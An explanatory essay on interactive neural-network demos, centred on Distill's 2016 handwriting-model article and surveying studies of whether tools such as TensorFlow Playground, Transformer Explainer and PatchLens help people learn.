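# Interactive Neural Network Demos as a Way to Build Intuition: From Distill's Handwriting Article to Interpretability Tools

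## What a playable demo is, and the research-debt argument for making one

A playable demo is a working model inside an interface that lets a person change the model's input or settings and immediately see the result. In machine learning, the model is usually a neural network running in a web browser, and the demo is meant to give people an intuition for how such networks behave. An early example is "Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network", a web article that Shan Carter, David Ha, Ian Johnson and Chris Olah published in December 2016. Readers write with a mouse or finger, and a small network responds as they write. People claim both that such demos teach novices and that they help researchers find things out, and each claim needs its own evidence.

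### Why the equations are not enough

A neural network consists of many small units that do arithmetic. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation for that input. For a unit with two inputs:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c)

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. A training procedure nudges them, over many examples, until the network's outputs come close to the right ones.

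One common choice for f returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. If the weights are 0.5 and −1, the constant is 1, and the second input is fixed at 2, then a first input of 1 gives a sum of −0.5 and an activation of 0. Raising the first input to 2 brings the sum to 0, so the activation stays at 0. Raising it by the same amount again, to 3, increases the activation to 0.5.

That is easy to follow for one unit, but the handwriting network has 500 memory cells, and the effect of changing one depends on the input and on the state of the others. The network also reads its input step by step and carries its state forward, so a small early difference can grow or die out. In practice, even a reader who has all the equations must run the network to find out what it will do with a shaky letter "g".

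A static figure shows the runs that the author picked. *Explorable Explanations* (Victor, 2011) gives an example from outside machine learning of what this leaves out. A textbook describes a digital audio filter with equations and two sample curves. Victor made the curves adjustable, and a reader who changes the two settings soon finds that the filter becomes unstable when the resonance is low and that the textbook's formula for the cutoff frequency is only an approximation, neither of which the printed version mentions. The demo gives readers a feel for the system and lets them check the author's description of it.

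One weakness of a playable demo, compared with a figure, is that readers see only what they happen to try. Victor complained that most interactive widgets drop people in a sandbox to work things out for themselves, and argued that an explanation needs an author to guide the reader and provoke questions.

A playable demo is different from a toy model, which is a deliberately small or simplified model that someone studies for its own sake. A researcher can study a toy model without making a demo, for example by training a network of five units and printing graphs of it in a PDF. A demo can also use a full-scale model, as when a web page has sliders attached to a large commercial language model. The handwriting article has both a demo and a toy model, which is one reason people confuse the two.

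### Forerunners

"Explorable explanation" is Victor's term for an article whose text and figures the reader can manipulate. The idea is older than the term. Red Blob Games, a site of interactive tutorials, traces it to the "Active Essay" that Alan Kay's team described in 2009, an essay that includes live simulations and pieces of their code. In machine learning, Andrej Karpathy's ConvNetJS trained small networks in a browser tab while the visitor watched, and Olah's blog explained network designs through diagrams.

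In a 2024 postscript, Victor complained that the label now seems to cover any article with interactive pictures, most of them meant to teach. He had meant a written argument based on models that readers can open, edit and use to rebut the author. Most interactions in current documents give readers less freedom than that. For *ViviDoc*, Tang, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 101 interactive documents from the web and classified their 482 interactions. Switching between preset options made up 38%, and moving a slider or similar control made up 25%. Another 11% let readers build something freely, including by drawing or by editing code or values.

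### The cost of understanding

Such articles take a lot of work, and Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, argued that the work is worth doing. They published the essay on 22 March 2017, three months after the handwriting article, so they were justifying something they were already doing. They wanted more distillation, meaning the refining and explaining of ideas. Interactive media are one way to do this, along with tutorials, textbooks and better notation.

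The analogy is with technical debt, programmers' name for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The essay lists four forms of research debt, which the AI Alignment Forum's reference page *Distillation & Pedagogy* quotes in full. Poor exposition means that no good explanation of an important idea exists. Undigested ideas are still as rough as when they were discovered, without the analogies and language that would make them easy to understand. Bad abstractions and notation persist because a field gets stuck with its first formalism, which is why an object with extra electrons has a negative charge. Noise is the mass of papers that nobody can filter, and Olah and Carter think it is the main way experts experience the debt. A playable demo could clearly help with the first two, but it does little about noise, and many mediocre demos would add to it.

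Underneath the list is a small economic model. Getting an idea from one person to another takes effort, which the essay calls interpretive labour, and the explainer and the audience can split it in different ways. Let *a* be the effort of making the explanation and *b* the effort each reader then needs to understand it. With N readers the total is

a + bN

The explainer puts in effort *a* once, and each of the N readers puts in effort *b*. Extra work on the explanation is worthwhile whenever it lowers *b* by more than that work divided by N, so with a large audience even a very small reduction can justify it.

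Olah and Carter derive the formula for a group of N researchers who all explain their work to one another, where it gives roughly how much time each member must spend. This limits how large a field can grow before its members can no longer follow each other's work. Past that limit, people specialise and the field fragments. To use invented figures, since the essay gives none for this, suppose each researcher has 500 hours a year for explaining and understanding work, spends 50 on explaining and needs 5 to understand one colleague. Each can then keep up with 90 colleagues. If everyone doubles the time spent explaining and this halves the time needed to understand, each can keep up with 160.

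Distill's editors reported giving some early articles more than 50 hours of help. Fifty hours is 180,000 seconds, so an article with 100,000 readers makes up for that time if it saves each reader 1.8 seconds. A paper with 200 readers would have to save each of them 15 minutes. The 50 hours and the 100,000 readers come from different texts and describe different things. The 50 hours come from the journal's 2021 farewell note and don't include the authors' own time. The 100,000 is the essay's figure for the average post on Olah's blog, which was unusually popular. The calculation also assumes that the demo saves effort, but a reader may well spend ten minutes playing with it and understand no more than before.

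Olah and Carter's other main claim is that a good explanation often involves "transforming the idea", not just polishing it. They say this can take as much effort and understanding as the discovery did, which makes *a* larger still. If they are right, researchers can't hand the job to people who don't know the subject.

### What happened to Distill

The author does all the work represented by *a*, while the readers get the benefit, and the formula doesn't capture this imbalance. Olah and Carter mostly blamed it for the shortage of distillers. They argued that good researchers gain little by diverting energy from results, and that people who would like to distil have no career path because others don't regard the work as a real contribution.

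Carter and Olah (2017) launched the journal *Distill* on 20 March 2017 as a remedy for research debt, and announced a prize and a set of authoring tools in the same post. In a second launch post in *Distill* that day, Nielsen (2017), a member of the steering committee, hoped for articles in which readers change a model, test hypotheses and immediately see what happens. Nielsen also stressed that Distill had the standard identifiers of a scholarly journal and that its articles would appear in Google Scholar, so authors could get academic credit for them.

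In July 2021 the editors gave up on that theory. They wrote in *Distill Hiatus* (Distill (2021)) that running the journal had done little to change how institutions judged unusual publications. The more liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and the journal hadn't persuaded the conservative ones. The editors now thought the main bottleneck was the effort such articles take and the rare combination of scientific and design skill they require. They offered no data on hiring or promotion, but their testimony carries some weight because it contradicts their own founding idea, which they had spent years acting on.

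In the note, the editors also write that they were volunteers with other jobs, that several had burned out, and that they found it hard to mentor authors whose articles they might then have to reject. They announced a one-year pause that might become indefinite. Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)* lists the journal's dates as 2017–2021.

All of this is consistent with the cost model and, if anything, confirms that *a* is large. But it is also evidence against the hope that a line on a CV would persuade enough people to take it on.

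### Can AI pay the cost?

If effort and scarce skills are the bottleneck, software that writes the demo might remove it. Tang and colleagues estimate that a Distill-style article takes days or weeks of work. Chatbots now produce something similar on request. Anthropic and OpenAI added interactive visual explainers in March 2026, and Google followed a month later, according to Why Try AI's *New Interactive Explainers* (2026). *Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (2026), which compares ways to generate animated explanations, cites OpenAI's October announcement of "Intelligent UI for everyone". Demos are therefore no longer in short supply, but their quality might be a problem.

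Wang, Wang and Wen (2026), in *Evaluating Interactivity*, built EE-Eval to measure interactivity. They had six models generate 2,497 explorable explanations of 127 computer-science concepts. EE-Eval treats each page as a set of states and transitions. For example, a page that animates a sorting algorithm might be idle, running or paused, and the reader's clicks move it from one state to the next. A language model reads the page's code and maps its states and transitions, and EE-Eval compares this map with an ideal one for the same concept. Experts wrote a few of the ideal maps, a language model produced the rest, and people checked them.

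The score has three parts. Structure has a weight of 0.4 and includes items like the number of states. A page with six states gets 0.75 on that item if the ideal has eight. Meaning, also weighted 0.4, compares the wording of labels and actions, and counts "idle" and "waiting" as close. The page gets the last 0.2 if the two maps match exactly, and otherwise gets none of it.

Six people with computer-science training rated a sample of 166 pages, with two raters per page. EE-Eval's scores correlated with their ratings of interactivity at 0.728, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.530 for a rival method that judged screenshots. Automatic tests of whether the buttons worked had a correlation of −0.600, perhaps because brittle tests fail most often on the more ambitious pages.

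The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because EE-Eval's scores tracked ratings of visual quality (0.690) almost as well as ratings of interactivity, even though it never examines a page's appearance. A likely reason is that the models ranged from two tiny open ones, Qwen1.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, to GPT-5 Mini. Weak models make pages that are bad in every way, so any sensible measure would score them low. Wang and colleagues also assembled a set of pages with exaggerated surface features, including some that looked good but had poor interaction. On that set, the correlation with interactivity fell to 0.210, which was not statistically significant. EE-Eval can therefore identify bad pages, but it is unclear whether it can distinguish decent ones from good ones. It also doesn't check whether the content is correct or whether anyone learns from it.

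Its models were also small or old by 2026. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *I-WebGenBench*, tested stronger models on 201 specifications drawn from research papers in five fields. Each model had to write a whole application in one attempt, and an automated browser then operated the controls to check whether anything on the page changed. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's applications ran, but its interaction rate ranged from 48% in economics to 66% in biology. (This rate is probably the share of controls that work. The paper's formula counts applications in which anything responds, but the paper also gives rates for single applications.) One page by another model, Kimi-K2.5, had a good-looking slider, plot and toggles, but none of them did anything.

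Judging a model on a single attempt is harsh, since no human developer works that way. *Harnessing Generative UI for Education* (Kovshov, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system that uses Gemini to write a classroom simulation, runs automatic checks on it and sends the faults back for correction. Only 3.5% of simulations passed every check at first, but 69.3% did after ten rounds. In a set of 40 requested topics, teachers of the relevant subjects accepted 86% of the simulations that had passed. Newer models can do some of this checking themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model can build a website and test that all its features work, so the problem Dai and colleagues measured, sliders that do nothing, seems temporary.

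Tang and colleagues had their system plan each interaction before writing any code, and the plan had to state what the reader should discover. On a page about π, for example, the reader should discover that circumference divided by diameter stays at about 3.14159 however far they drag the radius. With Gemini 3 Flash, planning first raised the interaction score from 3.24 to 4.58 out of 5. *PaperVoyager* (2026) takes a similar approach to research papers, with a system that lists the mechanisms worth showing and then builds them.

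Deciding what the reader should notice is close to what Olah and Carter meant by digesting an idea. But Tang and colleagues took their test topics from existing interactive documents, some of them in Distill, so a person had already found a good way to present each one. Their scores don't show whether AI can find a good way to present an idea that nobody has yet explained well.

Faster coding does make demos worthwhile for smaller audiences. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in February 2026 about building interactive explanations to understand code that AI had written. Each had an audience of one, too few to justify 50 hours of work.

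The saving in effort is real only if *b* falls too, and there is little evidence that it does. Kovshov and colleagues had not yet tested whether students learn from their simulations. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) compared AI-generated visualizations with carefully matched written explanations in courses at two institutions. The visualizations helped with some topics in the short run, but the benefit did not carry over to later exams.

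## The 2016 handwriting article: the model and its experiments

The network in *Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network* (Carter, Ha, Johnson and Olah, 2016) writes by repeatedly predicting where a pen will go next. It is a small version of a model from *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013). Handwriting is a convenient subject because anyone can judge the output at a glance.

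### How the model writes

Graves's data came from 221 people who wrote on a whiteboard that tracked the pen. Each recorded point has three numbers: how far the pen moved horizontally since the last point (dx), how far it moved vertically (dy), and a 1 if the pen then left the board or a 0 if it didn't. An average letter takes more than 25 points and a line about 700.

To write, the network repeats four steps:

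1. It takes in the last dx, dy and pen-lift value.
2. It updates its 500 memory cells.
3. From the cells, it computes a probability distribution over the next movement.
4. A random draw from that distribution gives the movement, which goes onto the screen and back into step 1.

The cells belong to a design called LSTM (long short-term memory). In simplified form, each one updates like this:

new value = f × old value + i × g

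The network computes new values for f, i and g at every step. Both f and i lie between 0 and 1; f sets how much of a cell's old value to keep, and i sets how much of the candidate g to add. If a cell holds 0.8, and f = 0.9, i = 0.5 and g = −0.4, its new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.52. A cell keeps its value for a long time if f stays near 1 and i stays near 0, so something like the slant of the writing can persist across a line.

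Step 3 uses a distribution because a single predicted point can fall between the movements that writers actually make. Suppose that at some point in the training data the pen goes two units left half the time and two units right the other half. If training penalises the squared error, the best single prediction is the average, zero, so the pen stays where it is, which nobody in the data did. In *Mixture Density Networks*, Bishop (1994) pointed out that the average of several correct answers need not be correct, and had the network output the parameters of a distribution instead.

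Graves's distribution is a mixture of 20 two-dimensional normal distributions, which one can picture as 20 hills of probability on the paper:

p(dx, dy) = π₁N₁(dx, dy) + … + π₂₀N₂₀(dx, dy)

The weights π add up to 1. Each hill also has a centre (two means), a width in each direction (two standard deviations) and a tilt (one correlation). The network outputs 121 numbers in total: 20 weights, 40 means, 40 standard deviations, 20 correlations and the probability of a pen lift. To generate a movement, the model picks a hill at random according to the weights, samples a point from it, and samples the pen lift separately. Training adjusts the network to give higher probability to the movements people made.

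When Graves plotted these distributions, the predictions within a stroke were small blobs that traced the letters. At the end of a stroke they spread out, because the next stroke could start almost anywhere. At these points the model also gave most of the weight to a different set of Gaussians.

Graves's own networks had about 3.4 million weights. A standard LSTM with 500 cells and these inputs and outputs has about 1.1 million, which would take up 4.3 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each. The article's model stores its weights as 8-bit integers, so each takes one of only 256 values and the total falls to about 1.1 megabytes before packaging. A browser can download that quickly and then run the model without a server. In an example that Ha released for artists and designers, the model takes up to 60 steps a second. The drawback of the small size is that the model mostly writes gibberish, according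 to the article.

### Temperature

Several of the demos have a slider labelled "variation", which sets what machine-learning researchers usually call the temperature, T. The rule is to raise every probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

If three options have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they keep those probabilities at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the powers are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At T = 0.1 the exponent is 10, and the first option's share exceeds 0.99.

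Pen movements are continuous, so the rule has to apply to the hills as well. For a single normal distribution, it multiplies the variance by T. A mixture has no such simple formula. For a later model of pen drawings, described in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, Ha and Eck (2017) applied the rule to the weights and separately multiplied each hill's variance by T. Graves had used a similar adjustment to make samples more legible, reasoning that good handwriting is smoother and more predictable than bad handwriting.

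The article's sliders start at values between 0.1 and 0.6, so a reader who doesn't move them sees neater and less varied writing than the model's learned distribution would produce.

### Writing and branching

"Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network" doesn't number its experiments, but one sensible grouping is free writing, branching strokes, the heatmap of cells, and live writing with the cells on display. Before these comes an opening demo in which the reader writes something and the model continues it, by default for 20 steps at a variation of 0.1.

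Someone with loopy handwriting can look for loops in the continuation. Graves found that a related network, given a line of a real person's handwriting, could continue in that person's style. But if the points are spaced as in Graves's data, 20 steps cover less than one average letter, so a reader has to lengthen the continuation to see much of the style carry over.

In the free-writing experiment, the model writes on its own and the reader adjusts the variation. Most of the marks are gibberish that looks like handwriting, but a few form real or nearly real words. The style stays roughly the same within a sample, which the authors attribute to the LSTM's memory. Graves's samples were similar, with common words such as "of" and "the" and plausible inventions such as "bryoes" and "lenrest".

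A reader can conclude that the network has learned the shapes of strokes and some habits of spelling. As the article points out, it is hard to conclude much more from one or two samples, because a malformed letter could come from a flaw in the model or from chance in the sampling.

At each point along a line the model has written, the article shows 50 possible continuations at once, each four steps long by default. Green strokes veer to the right of the path taken and orange ones to the left. The strokes bunch together where nearly all the continuations agree and spread out where almost anything could come next. Sometimes they split into two bundles, for example where the letter could become an "a" or a "g".

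I think this drawing technique is the best idea in the article because it shows the distribution itself, which no single sample can.

The picture still depends on the slider. If three continuations have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then 50 draws at T = 1 split into about 25, 15 and 10. At the default of 0.5 they split into about 33, 12 and 5, and at 0.1 they appear to agree completely. A continuation with a 2% chance of being drawn is also missing from 36% of such sets of 50.

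The article then draws the same branches over a person's handwriting to show what the model would have written if it had taken over at each point. The network receives the person's real movements as input, so its own mistakes don't build up. Where the person's stroke leaves the bundle of branches, the model gave that movement a low probability. The reader can't tell whether the handwriting is unusual or the model is poor.

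### Reading the cells

The rest of the article turns from the model's output to its 500 cells. A heatmap has one row per cell and one column per line segment of a handwriting sample. The colour of each square shows the cell's activation on that segment. Clicking a row colours the handwriting by that cell's activation, so the reader can see where it is high or low.

In the first version the rows are in no helpful order, and a reader might find one or two interesting cells by hunting. The authors suspected that cells work in groups, so they sorted the rows with one-dimensional t-SNE to put cells with similar behaviour next to each other. In the sorted version they picked out these patterns:

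| Cells | What the authors saw |
| --- | --- |
| 11–70, especially 25 and 55 | Direction and curvature of the pen's path |
| 136 and its neighbours | Horizontal position |
| Around 236 | Vertical position |
| 242 | Position within a word |
| Beyond 427 | Pen lifts; 494 seems to predict one |

The position cells are the most intriguing because the network receives only the latest movement, never a position. A cell that tracks horizontal position must in effect be adding up the dx values.

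But the authors read all of these roles off the heatmap by eye, and their wording ("seem", "appears to") is suitably cautious. English runs from left to right, so a cell that counted steps would look much like one that tracked horizontal position. With 500 cells, almost any pattern will also match some of them by chance. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the network uses the cell. To test that, one could hold cell 494 at a fixed value and check whether the probability of a pen lift changes. The authors report no experiment in which they altered a cell.

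In the last experiment, readers write and see the activations of all the cells in real time, so they can do some checking themselves. A reader who doubts the label on cell 136 can draw a long line from right to left. The cell's activation should reverse if it tracks position, but carry on as before if it counts steps. The result should be read with some caution, because long backward strokes are rare in English handwriting and the network may behave oddly on them. Readers control only the input, so this demo can't show how a cell affects the output either.

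### How far to trust the sorted order

Each cell's activations across the sample form a long list of numbers, and t-SNE compares these lists. For each cell, it converts the distance d to every other cell into a similarity proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

and rescales the similarities to add up to 1. The width σ differs from cell to cell. A setting called perplexity, roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has, determines it. The method then places the cells on a line, computes a second set of similarities from their positions there, and shifts them to bring the two sets closer together.

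"Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network" uses two tricks to get a better order. If a cell's values are mostly negative, its sign is flipped, which is harmless because flipping some of the weights as well leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The article also describes several definitions of distance. One blurred the activations, so that two cells with the same pattern one step apart would still count as close. Another also encouraged sharp changes to line up. The version used in the article compares percentiles of a cell's activation within a neighbourhood, which seemed to give slightly better results. Choosing a distance because the picture looks tidier is reasonable for making a diagram readable, but it weakens the picture as evidence of how the network is organised.

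Johnson, who made the heatmaps, already knew t-SNE's pitfalls. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016), published in *Distill* by October, had demonstrated them interactively. In one example, 500 random points from a single featureless cloud in 100 dimensions formed dramatic clusters when plotted at a perplexity of 2. In another, one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another pair. A perplexity of 50 showed this well with 50 points per cluster, but none of the values tried did with 200. Results can also differ between runs with the same settings. Of five runs on a knotted loop at perplexity 2, two produced a circle and three broke the loop, though all five agreed at perplexity 50.

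t-SNE can split even very simple data into pieces. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, ran it on 2,000 points along a straight line, at a perplexity of 5. The two-dimensional plots broke the line into many pieces, in different places depending on the starting layout. Picking the run with the best score doesn't solve this. A random start scored slightly better than a more careful one (−5.482 against −5.476, where lower is better) but preserved the line less well, and an unbroken straight line scored far worse than either, at −1.123.

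Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that clusters can also look much stronger than they are. Their proof uses the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. In the formula above, this multiplies each of a cell's similarities by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ²), and the rescaling cancels it. Suppose one neighbour is at distance 1 and another at distance 2. Adding 99 to the squares gives distances of 10 and about 10.15. The second neighbour was twice as far away as the first and is now about 1.5% farther, but t-SNE produces the same plot.

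The order of the groups in the handwriting heatmap means little. In *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding*, Linderman, Rachh and colleagues (2017) used one-dimensional t-SNE on 49,000 retinal cells and found generally the same clusters as in two dimensions, but they warned that the relative positions of clusters are generally meaningless. So the heatmap's direction cells at the top and pen-lift cells at the bottom aren't necessarily opposites, and one kind of cell could end up in two separate bands.

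The heatmap is still safer than the usual t-SNE scatter plot, because it uses t-SNE only to order its rows. The colours show the actual activations, so a reader who doubts that two neighbouring cells behave alike can compare their rows. A scatter plot doesn't allow this check, and *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that practitioners still commonly interpret distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve them.

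### Who built what

Ha trained the model and rewrote it in JavaScript, which runs in web browsers. Carter wrote the article and built the demos of the model's output. Johnson made the final diagrams of the cells, and Olah contributed core ideas for the diagrams and edited the text.

Ha later described the project as a kind of "meta-experiment" that set out to give people skilled in visualization a trained model with a simple interface and let them experiment, instead of Ha working on the visualizations directly. In the version Ha released, a program needs only a few commands: create a starting state, update it with a pen movement, get the probability distribution, and draw a sample at a given temperature.

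This design suits the article's experiments. Because the state is an ordinary object in the program, a designer can produce the branching strokes by copying it, running the copy forward four steps, and repeating this 50 times, without disturbing the original line. The state also contains the cell values, so a designer can make a heatmap by assigning each value a colour. Neither task requires knowing how to train a network.

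The authors end by saying they believe machine-learning models are seen as black boxes partly because people usually build them in separate programming environments from the ones used for interfaces. They write that having an easily inspectable model in the same environment as the graphics was "very productive for prototyping and exploring new ideas". This claim rests on their own experience, since they made no comparison with a team that worked in the usual way, but the variety of demos in one short article gives it some support. The claim is about building the demos, and the authors didn't test what readers learned from them.

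## What learners gain from interactive demos: tests from TensorFlow Playground to PatchLens

Carter, who wrote the handwriting article, also worked on TensorFlow Playground, a web page where visitors train a small neural network. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) explains its design. The handwriting network is already trained, and readers can change only its input and a few output settings. In the Playground, they choose the data and the shape of the network, press play, and watch whether it learns.

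### TensorFlow Playground

The network receives the coordinates of a point in a square, x₁ and x₂. In a typical task, it has to learn which of two classes each point belongs to. Because there are only two inputs, a single small heatmap can show a unit's activation at every point in the square, and each unit's box contains one.

Suppose one class fills a disc in the middle of the square and the other forms a ring around it. A unit in the first layer adds up its weighted inputs, so the boundary in its heatmap is a straight line:

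w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c = 0

No straight line separates a disc from a ring around it, but a unit in the next layer can combine three or more first-layer units whose lines enclose the disc. Its heatmap shows a closed region, and a visitor can follow the steps that produce it from left to right across the screen. The Playground also offers squares and products of the coordinates as extra inputs. With x₁² and x₂² as inputs, a single unit with weights of −1 and −1 and a constant of r² has a sum that is positive inside a circle of radius r and negative outside it, so the network needs no layers between input and output.

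Visitors can also change the number of layers and units, the fixed function in each unit, the noise in the data, and several training settings, including the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In one of the paper's examples, a network trained at the maximum learning rate still fails to classify the data after many passes through it.

Interface designers use the term "direct manipulation" for changes that are "rapid, incremental and reversible". Reversibility lets a visitor undo a failed experiment in a few seconds. It also lets them check cause and effect by changing one setting, seeing what happens, and changing it back to see whether the effect goes away. TensorFlow Playground has the tagline "You can't break it. We promise." Its web address updates with every change, so a teacher can send students a link to an exact configuration.

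Smilkov and colleagues reported that onlookers laughed and even gasped as they watched a network in TensorFlow Playground fail to classify two interleaved spirals, and that Reddit users competed to find settings that worked. They ran no controlled test. Their observations are good evidence that people enjoy the Playground, but don't show what anyone learned from it.

Nine years later, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) compared such tools more systematically, including their own training visualizer, NeuroViz. In NeuroViz, green pulses carry activations forward through the network, red pulses carry error signals back, and a weight changes only when the red pulse arrives. Thirty-one graduate students spent five to seven minutes with each of seven tools and rated them. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, NeuroViz averaged 81.0 and the Playground 77.8, a difference that was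 not statistically significant.

All of the students had already studied neural networks. Of the 26 who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent they found neural networks. These are opinions, and the students took no knowledge test that would show whether they had learned anything.

### Explorables against the same text on paper

The largest controlled study tested four of Google's AI Explorables, which are web articles with live figures. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) recruited US adults online and analysed data from 605. The topics were language models, fairness, diversity, and the worldviews built into datasets. Each topic had three groups of about 50 people. One group used the explorable, one read a PDF with the same explanations but no interaction, and one had no tutorial.

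All participants answered two multiple-choice questions about a realistic case before the tutorial and new ones afterwards. In one case, a company screens job applications with an AI system trained on ten years of résumés. Participants had to identify the main problem and then choose ways to reduce it.

Scores in the explorable groups rose significantly on three topics. On dataset worldviews, for example, the average rose by 0.14, from 0.53 to 0.67, where 1 is a perfect score. The group with no tutorial also improved, by 0.12, from 0.46 to 0.58. The second set of questions may have been easier, or people may have improved with practice, and either would raise scores in every group. On these figures, the explorable added about 0.02 to the gain people made without a tutorial.

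A comparison with the no-tutorial group still wouldn't show that interactivity was responsible, because the explorable also contains text. The PDF group is the right comparison for that. Zhao and colleagues fitted a regression across all four topics:

post-test = β₀ + β₁ × pre-test + β₂ × PDF + β₃ × no tutorial + error

"PDF" is 1 for people who read the PDF and 0 for everyone else, and "no tutorial" is coded the same way. So β₂ is the average difference between PDF readers and explorable users who had the same pre-test score. The estimate was −0.01 (p = .642). With a standard error of 0.03, the data are compatible with an advantage of up to about 0.07 for the explorables or 0.05 for the PDFs. People with no tutorial scored 0.04 lower than explorable users, which was not significant either (p = .127).

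On the language-model topic, scores fell somewhat in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. This can't be the whole explanation, since people who had no tutorial also did worse. Harder questions in the second set would explain the pattern more simply.

More hopefully, the paper also reports that explorable users could apply what they learned to other topics. In its main test, a group counted as generalising if it did about as well on other topics as on its own. A group that had learned nothing about its own topic could therefore pass, and the language-model group did pass, even though its scores had fallen. A second regression gives better evidence, because it compares people with equal scores on their own topic. Among them, those without a tutorial did worse on other topics than explorable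 users (−0.14, p = .001). But PDF readers did not differ significantly from explorable users (−0.06, p = .19), so the benefit may come from having any tutorial.

Zhao and colleagues call their results "compelling evidence" for interactive simulations. Their regressions don't support that, at least when the simulations are compared with a well-written PDF. But each test had only two questions, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

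### Transformer Explainer against a blog and a video

A smaller study found a clear advantage for Transformer Explainer, a demo of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The demo runs GPT-2, a small, old language model, in the visitor's browser. GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's numbers with information from earlier tokens. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a probability.

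Users type their own text, open any step to see the arithmetic, and move a temperature slider like the one in the handwriting article. In one example, lowering the temperature raises the probability of the top word, "visualize", from 22% to 73%.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested *Transformer Explainer* by randomly assigning non-experts to use it, read a popular blog post about GPT-2, or watch a video series by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. The 90 people in the final sample had up to 45 minutes, then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions. Tool users got 73.3% of the questions right. They did significantly better than blog readers and video viewers (p = 0.021 for each), who did equally badly.

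These tests were one-sided, so only a difference in the tool's favour counted as evidence. A two-sided test would roughly double each p-value to 0.042, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The exclusions are a bigger worry. Cho and colleagues began with 128 participants and removed 38 (30%) for signs that they hadn't engaged with the material or had rushed the quiz. To stay in, people had to answer at least two of three simple questions about their assigned resource, such as the range of the tool's temperature slider. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but removing people afterwards can make them differ. If the check was harder to pass for one resource than for another, the people left in that group would be unusually attentive.

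Even without that problem, the study could not isolate the effect of interactivity. The tool also differs from the video in its wording, pictures and order of explanation, and any of these could account for the higher scores. Zhao and colleagues kept the text the same, so their study is a better test of interactivity. Cho and colleagues provide better evidence on the practical question of whether a beginner should spend 45 minutes with this tool or with a well-known video.

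One result hints that interaction helped. Scores were comparatively low on the one learning objective that the tool didn't cover interactively, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately after attention. But only one question tested that objective, and it may just have been hard.

Transformer Explainer had more than 563,000 users shortly before the paper was presented in April 2026, according to Georgia Tech's *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math than Human*. Yet the students in Sharma and Rawassizadeh's study rated its usability at only 66.9, 14 points below NeuroViz, which is another reason not to use usability ratings as a guide to learning.

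### PatchLens: intervening inside a language model

Transformer Explainer's users can change what goes into the model and how it picks a word, but not the numbers in between. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets people without a technical background change those too. It adapts two techniques from interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network represent and compute. PatchLens runs on remote computers, so users can work with much larger models than a browser could hold, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion weights.

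The logit lens reads a model's unfinished work as words. Normally the model converts a token's list of numbers, h, into scores for possible next tokens only after the last layer. In simplified form:

scores = W × h

W is a table with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same table to the h produced by an earlier layer. Suppose h has only two numbers, 0.5 and 2, and the rows for "Rome" and "Paris" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are then 0.5 for "Rome" and 2 for "Paris", which give probabilities of about 18% and 82% if those are the only two tokens in the vocabulary.

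PatchLens displays the results as a grid with a row for each input token and a column for each layer. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", Llama's state at "Tower" after layer 20 is closest to "France", with "Paris" in third place. So information about the right country is present by then, but this doesn't show that the model uses it, because later layers may overwrite or ignore it.

Activation patching tests for use, by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. The procedure goes like this:

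1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which leads to "Paris", and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which leads to "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 replace the state at "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the saved state from "Tower".

The model now outputs "Paris", so the copied state was enough to change the answer in this prompt. That doesn't mean the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location only there, or that the same patch would work for another pair of landmarks. In PatchLens, the user runs the test once, by dragging a cell from one grid to the other. Researchers repeat it over many layers, positions and prompts before they draw a general conclusion.

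Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned non-experts to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer and analysed results from 61 people, 32 who used PatchLens and 29 who used Transformer Explainer. On a multiple-choice test, PatchLens users averaged 7.44 out of 13 and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference (PatchLens minus Transformer Explainer) runs from −2.78 to 0.34, so Transformer Explainer may be better by nearly three questions, or the two may be about equal. PatchLens is unlikely to be better by more than about a third of a question.

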